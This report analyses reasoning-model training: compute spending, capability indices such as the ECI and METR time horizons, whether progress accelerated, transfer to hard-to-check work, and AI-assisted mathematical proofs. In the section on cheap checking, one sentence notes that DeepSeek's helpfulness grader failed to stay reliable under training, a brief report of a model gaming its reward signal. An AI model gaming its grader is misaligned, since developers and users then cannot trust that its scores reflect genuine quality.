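Experiments take a large share of the compute too. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the longest run used at most a quarter of the total, and the rest went to experiments that determined what to run. Final runs seem to take an even smaller share at companies. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about 10% of that went to the final training of models it released. Epoch AI found that final runs also accounted for a minority of this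 spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

A company that needs to spend nine dollars on these trials for every dollar of final training can't put its whole budget into one run. But if the method becomes stable enough to need fewer trials, the company can move compute from them to the final run without buying more chips. Reliable S-curves would help by letting developers spot and abandon weak methods early.

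A third limit is time. Each update depends on the one before, so a company can't shorten training simply by adding processors. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took about 69 seconds each. If each update had to wait an hour for a model to finish a long software task, 10,000 of them would take more than a year. Developers can reduce the wait by updating the model while it is still writing other answers, as ScaleRL does, but the model then learns from answers written by slightly outdated versions of itself. They can also use more attempts and fewer updates, up to the point where Cheng and colleagues found that more attempts stop helping. DeepSeek's approach with V4 can also save time, because a company can train ten specialists at the same time and merge them afterwards.

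## How much faster capability has risen since reasoning models appeared

Models have improved faster since September 2024 than before on most scales that go back far enough to compare. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on its capability index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. How much of this difference is real, and how much is due to reasoning, depends partly on how researchers build such scales.

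No single benchmark covers the whole period, because the newest models score close to 100% on many tests from 2023, and models from 2023 score close to zero on tests hard enough to challenge the newest ones.

### Two scales that span several years

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is then

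score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the difficulty D is 150 and the slope α is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 27%, one at 160 scores 73% and one at 170 scores 88%. On a steeper benchmark, with α at 0.2, the model at 160 would score 88%.

Epoch AI fits all of these numbers together, so it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the results rather than from anyone's judgment. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Because of the joint fit, a model's score can change when results for other models are added.

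The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't make GPT-5 15% better. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

METR's time horizon starts from how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a similar curve:

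P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would complete 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

In METR's first series of estimates, the horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4, 22 minutes for o1-preview, 91 minutes for o3 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The range for Opus 4.5 was 109 to 1,225 minutes, presumably because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

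METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, estimates that the horizon doubled every three months for models from 2025 alone, and every four months for those from 2024 and 2025 together. That is roughly tenfold growth a year.

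### Eight curves and four measures

A few fast months can look like a new trend, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures. Three of the measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index built from results on individual questions, with a formula like the ECI's.

The fourth came from WeirdML, a test in which models write programs that classify data. Guessing earns some credit, and perfect accuracy is impossible on some questions, so Epoch AI rescaled the results. If guessing gives 25% and the best possible result is 85%, a raw score of 55% becomes (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 50%.

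In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Line with at most one bend | Two straight segments, or one | A new pace from the best-fitting date |
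| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace itself grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it began with models released up to June 2024, fitted every curve, and measured each one's prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI chose six months in advance as the main test period, but also tested predictions for the next release alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

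The choice of models could also affect the result, so Epoch AI ran the comparison on record-setting models, on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on the best score available each day, with and without smoothing between records. Without smoothing, a company that split one improvement into five releases would seem to be progressing faster. Epoch AI also left out data points one at a time, or 10% of the days at a time, to see whether the result depended on a few observations. The main conclusions held in all these checks.

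On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line rose two to three times as steeply. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on some measures, so the study left the growth rate uncertain. The choice of curve matters little for describing the past two years but greatly for forecasting, because the split curve continues at a steady pace while the hyperbolic one goes to infinity.

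The reasoning split also used a label for each model, while the other seven curves used only dates and scores. This is fair, because anyone could have known most of those labels on the day of release, but the split's advantage over the smooth curves doesn't come only from its shape.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily fail to show a real change of pace.

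### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the ECI with newer models. On its trend lines, scores rise 14 points a year across the 13 reasoning models that had set a record among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They rise 6 points a year across ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

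When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the slower line at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower pace. If the slower line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, while the reasoning line reached 162.

The index and the time horizon show changes of roughly the same size. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 6 points a year means one every ten months. METR's own figures are about 3.5 and 7 months.

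Epoch AI counted GPT-4.5 and every model released before it as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as reasoning.

This avoids classifying each model individually, but it puts some in the wrong group. GPT-4.1, the first Kimi K2 and the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3 all came out after GPT-4.5 and answered without a long reasoning trace. None of them set an overall record, so they don't affect the reasoning line, but they would have affected the slower, non-reasoning line. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025, almost three points above where that line would have been by then.

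The rule also doesn't account for how much models in each group were trained on outputs from the other. DeepSeek-V3 counts as non-reasoning, although DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an early version of R1. Some of the benefit of reasoning training is therefore counted in the non-reasoning group.

### A record above the trend

Epoch AI extended the trend line for reasoning models beyond June 2026. It projected a score of 168.8 for 3 December, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model.

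Claude Fable 5.2 set the newest record, 174, on its release on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The projection for that week was 168.0, with an upper limit of 174.1, so the score was just inside the range. At 14 points a year, the projection would not have reached 174 until about April 2027.

Part of that lead may come from changes to the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the same models at 169 and 166. If two or three of Fable 5.2's points come from the same changes, it would score 171 or 172 on the earlier scale, still above the line but not remarkable.

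Epoch AI then changed its statistical method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) justifies the change by its better estimates of uncertainty. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how the method handles perfect scores. No finite capability gives a perfect score in the ECI formula, so 100% has to be replaced with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number can greatly affect the result. With an α of 0.1, a score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 69 points above.

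For now, the November record counts against one prediction. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of training compute and could no longer grow so cheaply. A reader of the post thought the slowdown had already begun, because the horizon at 80% success seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. Some METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates. The ECI shows no slowdown through November 2026. Bogaart and her colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research may be speeding up progress, but they point out that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

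### What reasoning was worth in pre-training compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary model would have needed about 10 times as much pre-training compute to match an early reasoning model. This factor, which Epoch AI calls the compute-equivalent gain, is another way to measure the change.

The calculation for o1 began with the older GPT models. The researchers plotted their benchmark scores against pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, s(C). They then found the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor:

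gain = s⁻¹(score of o1) / (compute of GPT-4o)

Suppose that ten times more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4. If the ordinary model scores 50% and the reasoning model 80%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a gain equivalent to 10 times more compute. If the reasoning model scores 90%, the odds are 9:1 and the gain is equivalent to 38 times more compute. Ten more points in the score almost quadruple the estimate, which is why results from different benchmarks vary so much.

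Epoch AI estimated that o1 at high effort improved on GPQA Diamond by as much as it would have with about 9 times the training compute. It also studied three other OpenAI reasoning models and used two sets of mathematics problems. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so a gain equivalent to 10 times the compute required very little extra compute.

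For Anthropic's models, the researchers assumed, as Ord did, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ran from 1 to 100, again centered on about 10. With the longest thinking budget, the gain was four times higher on a mock AIME than on GPQA. These estimates are the source of the even split between training and longer thinking that Ord disputed. The split is on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10 would be about 3.2 from training times 3.2 from longer thinking.

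The figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, for several reasons. The gain depends on how long the model thinks, and extended thinking made 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. The pairs are partly guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The curves are based on few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions.

Another weakness would make the estimate too low. Each GPT model had better training methods than the one before as well as more compute, but the curve shows the whole improvement as an effect of compute. This overstates what compute did, and so understates how much of it would be needed to match o1. Very large gains are also hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude bigger than today's.

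Even so, Epoch AI considers the gain plausibly larger than that from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 10 equals about two years of growth.

### Did reasoning cause the acceleration?

The clearest evidence that reasoning training raised scores comes from pairs of closely related models. These are their ECI scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

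| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.4 | o1: 142.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 136.2 | 1.0 |

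Each score is uncertain by a few points, and the Claude and GPT pairs may differ in more than reasoning. But DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and released them less than a month apart. Four of the five differences are larger than the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's two lines.

The steeper slope is harder to explain because developers began using more inference compute, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write reasoning traces, all within a few months. Epoch AI says that "reasoning" is a convenient name for this group of changes. Dates alone can't show which change mattered most, and in practice the changes depend on one another, since reinforcement learning made long traces useful.

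The timing also looks wrong at first. In an earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI looked for the date at which a bend would fit best and found 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so all of it fell before the first reasoning model. (The same method put a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.)

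That analysis required the two segments to meet, however, so it could not represent a jump. If scores jump in September and then climb faster, the best-fitting connected line has to bend before then to reach the higher level. In Epoch AI's two lines from September 2026, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A bend in spring 2024 is therefore about what a jump in September would produce.

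A more serious problem is that non-reasoning models also began improving faster. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best non-reasoning model a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Over the following year the non-reasoning record rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The reasoning record rose about 13 points a year between o1 and Claude Fable 5. The non-reasoning average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year nearly as fast as the reasoning era. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so non-reasoning models may have improved more in the first year than these scores suggest.

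Some of that second year's progress may also be due to reasoning models, since some other models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were trained on their outputs. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already above the old level before o1-preview came out. Something other than reasoning models probably contributed to the acceleration in 2024, so comparing 14 with 6 overstates how much reasoning models changed the pace.

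Evidence from outside the ECI suggests the opposite. In tests by Ward and colleagues, the time horizon of models without written reasoning took about twice as long to double as the time horizon of models with reasoning traces did on software tasks. The tasks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that models' ability to use a trace has improved faster than their ability to answer without one.

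All three measures that accelerated also depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, but when Hong (2026) tested them on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard for an Epoch AI employee.

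### Could the acceleration come from the scales?

Some critics doubt that these scales can show an acceleration. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference in ECI points comes from the assumed formula. A different formula could fit the results about as well while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another, which could make a constant pace look like an acceleration, or the reverse.

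Their stronger argument is that the choice of benchmarks can make progress appear to speed up. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. Suppose mathematics scores rise by 10 points a year and writing scores by 2. An index that weights them equally rises by 6 points a year. If new tests raise the weight on mathematics to 80%, the index then rises by 8.4 points a year, even though neither skill is improving faster.

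Newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, so the same improvement in capability raises the score more. The steepness α is supposed to correct for this, but this works only if the curves of all benchmarks have the same basic shape.

METR's scale may have a similar problem. It combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends at about the point where models move beyond the short set. Small gains in reliability per step also raise success on long tasks much more than on short ones. If METR's scale does have this problem, the ECI and the time horizon could share a distortion, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

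WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, because both sides would expect its straight line. The critics would expect it from a single test that hasn't changed, and Epoch AI would expect it because reinforcement learning hasn't targeted the test. The mathematics index helps only a little, because although Epoch AI estimated a difficulty and a steepness for each question separately, the hardest questions still come mostly from newer benchmarks.

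The jump from GPT-4o to o1 doesn't depend on the choice of scale, because o1 solved eight times as many of the same AIME problems.

Measuring the lead of reasoning models in months instead of points is one way to check the slope, since stretching the scale doesn't change which model reached a level first. Ordinary models took five and a half months to match o1-mini, when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. They took about nine months to match o1, if the first to match it was the Instruct version of Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The growing lead suggests that reasoning models really were improving faster. But two comparisons are weak evidence, and Qwen3-Max's score is uncertain, with a 90% range of 141 to 158. Models that can answer with or without a trace may also have matched o1 sooner with their thinking switched off.

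## Whether the gains reach tasks that are hard to check

The scales that show faster progress draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Most paid work can't be checked this way. The gains should still spread to fields such as law, design and management if reasoning training teaches models general habits. If it improves only the tasks a program can check, the faster progress is little evidence of improvement in those fields.

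Nearly two years of evidence suggest that models have improved at tasks that are hard to check, but much more at tasks that are easy to check. It is less clear whether skill carried over from the checkable tasks to the others, or whether developers found ways to grade more kinds of work.

### The argument from cheap checking

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI made the case in early 2025 that the gains would be narrow. He argued that reinforcement learning can in theory improve a model at any task that can be scored, but that it needs an enormous number of scores, so where it works in practice depends on how hard each one is to obtain.

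R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, and software marked all of them. Barnett gives the contrasting example of a robotic arm learning to load a dishwasher, which can take several minutes per attempt. At five minutes each, one arm would need 50 years to make 5.3 million attempts. A video editor who spent ten minutes judging each of 5.3 million clips would need more than 400 working years.

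Even when a task is easy to score, the model must sometimes succeed at it before training can reinforce anything. Barnett therefore adds that the pre-training text has to contain a lot of information about the task. Video editing is hard to score, and the text covers it poorly. Manuals for the software are widely available online, but hardly anyone has written down why an experienced editor moves a cut by half a second.

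He calls tasks that meet both conditions "pure reasoning tasks", and he defines them fairly broadly. The grader can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, or another language model, provided that it judges quality reliably. For example, philosophers widely regard Paul Grice's 1975 paper *Logic and Conversation* as a strong argument, although nobody can verify it formally. Barnett thinks that if a model can recognize quality of that sort, reasoning training could also improve legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling.

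That concession makes the argument more plausible but harder to refute, since almost any task outside mathematics where models succeed could be called gradable after the fact. The argument also depends on graders that stay reliable when models are trained against them, and DeepSeek's helpfulness grader failed to do so.

### The argument that habits carry over

Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, a newsletter article from soon after R1's release, predicted a much wider effect. Its premise is that writing out steps suits how language models handle information, whatever the subject. Training on mathematics may therefore teach a model how to use a reasoning trace in general, including when to plan, check a step or go back.

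The article's more practical argument is that reasoning training teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems. A model that can tell hard questions from easy ones can use that skill on contracts as well as equations. Better models are also better graders, which would let developers extend the training to new fields, and the resulting models would be better graders still.

Some evidence already suggested that the gains reached tasks that are hard to check. OpenAI had trained reasoning models on its safety policies, using a language model to judge how the policies applied to each answer, and reported that the behavior generalized well to unfamiliar situations. R1 was at or near the top of a leaderboard for creative writing and humor. It also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, in both accuracy and how well its stated confidence matched its results.

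R1's success at humor is weak evidence for transfer, though, because DeepSeek didn't train R1 only on checkable problems. The 800,000 worked examples included writing, and the last round of training used a grader for helpfulness.

A proper test would be to train a model only on checkable problems and then measure it on other kinds of tasks. DeepSeek's scores for each stage of R1 come close to this, because the first round of reinforcement learning used only reasoning problems. In that round, R1 gained 15 points on AIME and 5.7 on AlpacaEval, the test of general requests. The final round, which used preference graders, raised AlpacaEval by another 25.5 points.

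Some skill seems to have carried over, with a gain perhaps a third as large as in mathematics, but training directly on people's preferences helped far more. Points on different tests aren't really comparable, and part of the 5.7-point gain may come from the reward for keeping each trace in one language, which made R1 easier to read. The evidence also comes from only one model, from January 2025.

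One reason to expect partial transfer is that checking work helps only if the model can recognize a mistake. A model that has learned to reread the contracts it writes will catch a clause that contradicts another, but it will gain nothing from rereading its stories if it can't tell a dull one from a good one.

### What paired models show

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as ten times more pre-training compute. In the same article, it compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on each benchmark in its collection that had results for both. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of these benchmarks, but added more than five percentage points on most of the others.

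This effect is broader than the one researchers had found for prompting. Sprague and colleagues collected results from 2024 and earlier and found that asking a model to reason step by step raised scores by less than one point outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

The exceptions don't line up neatly with how hard the answers are to check:

| Benchmark | Task | Easy to mark? | Benefit from reasoning |
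|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | Yes | Large |
| GeoBench | Guessing where someone took a photograph | Yes | Barely any |
| Lech Mazur's Writing | Writing engaging fiction | No | Barely any |
| AidanBench | Giving creative answers to open questions | No | Clear |

Fiction and contest mathematics fit Barnett's argument. GeoBench does not, because a program can instantly check the guessed coordinates against the true ones. Epoch AI suggests that models' handling of images held them back on GeoBench, and that developers had worked less on this skill than on mathematics. But VPCT, which also uses images, did show a benefit from reasoning. On AidanBench, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two settings of o3-mini all beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

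Easy checking therefore seems neither sufficient for progress nor strictly necessary. It makes training possible, but a developer still has to do the training, and the model still needs the underlying ability. Epoch AI thinks that ease of checking and the use of images both matter, but says it can't predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

The 10% figure probably flatters reasoning models. A benchmark needs a score, so the people who build benchmarks prefer questions with definite answers, and these are the questions on which reasoning training works best. Suppose that it adds 12 points on tasks with checkable answers and 2 points on all others. If 90% of benchmarks have checkable answers, the average gain across them is

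0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 points.

For someone whose job is 30% checkable tasks, the average gain is

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 points.

Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for their importance to AI progress or the economy, which helps a little, but it can only choose from benchmarks that already exist. The flat trend on WeirdML shows that gains can fail to reach even checkable tasks when the tasks' rules differ from training conditions.

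### Barnett's forecast for mathematics

Barnett also made a testable forecast, giving a chance of roughly 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove theorems better than top human mathematicians. The AI would have 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement autonomously. Its average success rate would have to be higher than any individual mathematician could achieve in the same time.

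Mathematics suits the training method unusually well because a computer can check an entire proof. Mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A model can write thousands of attempts, and software can check them without a human grader.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

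determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of a table with n rows and n columns are each the sum of the same n! products, except that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. Those signs make possible a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant of a large table quickly. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists. VP is the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

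Anthropic's proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that computing the permanent takes at least about

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. In the second form, the power of n itself keeps growing with n, so it eventually passes any fixed power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker result. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is far more than either bound, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out. The result matters partly because computer scientists had long treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

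An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. That comes close to what Barnett meant by working autonomously. People did choose the problem, but Barnett's test also has people supply the statement.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is a less clear case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because Alpöge guided the work over months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter by Alpöge that supports this argument only in part.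 Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the right analogy for the full problem, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

The proof also shows how well checking can scale. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that its final theorem matched experts' existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

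The proof is 17 million lines long, and Williams says that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell so far whether its ideas will help elsewhere in mathematics. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is correct, but it can't score how short, illuminating or useful the argument is, and this proof is weakest so far in those respects.

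In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, and the papers go on to construct infinitely many.

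None of this was an official run of Barnett's test. Famous successes are also weak evidence of how AI would do on an arbitrary statement, because companies publicize what worked. The most useful figure comes from OpenAI's mass release in October, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it attempted more than 3,700.

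Barnett's forecast sets the bar at the best individual mathematician, who would be lucky to settle one long-standing open problem in 30 days, let alone 372 across many fields. By that standard, a failure rate above 90% is not poor. The forecast has come true in substance, more than a year early, although no one has given a mathematician and a model the same random list and a month to work on it.

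Other forecasters did much worse. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, put it around 2035. Barnett did better by reasoning that a field where answers can be checked perfectly and with little effort should improve very quickly once developers spend heavily on it.

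AI still cannot solve some problems. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

### Work that no program can mark

Barnett expected AI mathematicians to arrive significantly earlier than AI workers who can use a computer as reliably as a human professional. He also expected most economically valuable tasks to remain hard to automate for a long time because good data on how people do them is lacking.

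The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is a fair test of whether the gains reach tasks that are hard to check. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

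The odds of an acceptable result rose from about 1:39 to about 1:1.4 in thirteen months, a 27-fold improvement. Another improvement of that size would bring the score to 95%, but the remaining projects are presumably harder, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

The record also depends on a single model, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the record-setting model falls short on three projects out of five, which is too many for a freelancer to keep many clients. Barnett correctly predicted that AI mathematicians would come before reliable substitutes for human workers, which have not arrived. But he seems to have been too pessimistic about how fast models would improve at the second kind of work.

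Programming falls between the two, because tests can show whether code runs correctly but not whether it is clear or fits the rest of the project. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%, which means it still failed to meet this standard about half of the time.

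### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. When frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

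The Remote Labor Index rules out the version of this view in which models barely improve at open-ended work. It can't settle whether the gap between mathematics and open-ended work is growing, because the two have no common unit of progress. The gap shrank from about 97 percentage points to about 59 when measured against a mathematics test on which models already score near 100%. But that test can't measure further progress, and over the same period AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics may well have pulled further ahead if progress is judged by the hardest thing a model can do.

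Freelance projects are also less open-ended than research. The client has already decided what to make, and evaluators can compare the agent's work with a finished human version. A researcher has to choose the question, and may not know for months whether it was worth asking. Hong's finding that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for an Epoch AI employee fits the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues seem to be right that a large gap exists, but testing their claim that it is growing will require repeated results on the same open-ended tasks, which they plan to collect.

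The rise in freelance scores doesn't show that habits learned in mathematics carried over, either. Developers have been buying training environments and building graders for more kinds of work, so the models may have improved through training on similar projects. The difference hardly matters to customers, but it matters a great deal for forecasts, because transfer would bring progress to every field at once, whereas new graders bring it one field at a time and each grader costs money to build.

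This matters most in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that the same methods should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Barnett had expected the opposite for the next few years, because much of AI research depends on slow and expensive experiments. Each view fits part of the work. A program can immediately measure whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method still works at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's chips.

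## How the method passed from one developer to the others

Five months after OpenAI released o1-preview, most of its main competitors had a reasoning model. The basic method spread quickly because most of its components were already public and DeepSeek soon published a detailed recipe. Matching the newest models takes longer. Models with downloadable weights have typically taken seven to nine months to reach a leading model's score.

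| Developer | First reasoning release | Date | Months after o1-preview | Downloadable weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | Not until R1 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | Late November 2024 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | About 4 | No |
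| xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | 19 February 2025 | 5.3 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | No |
| Mistral AI | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 | Smaller version only |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 18.8 | No |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own pages, including DeepSeek's launch notice (2024), Google's developer changelog, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), Anthropic's product page, and Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025). Alibaba's model card, *QwQ 32B Preview* (Qwen, 2024), gives only the month, but Willison's *QwQ* (2024) linked to the model on 27 November.

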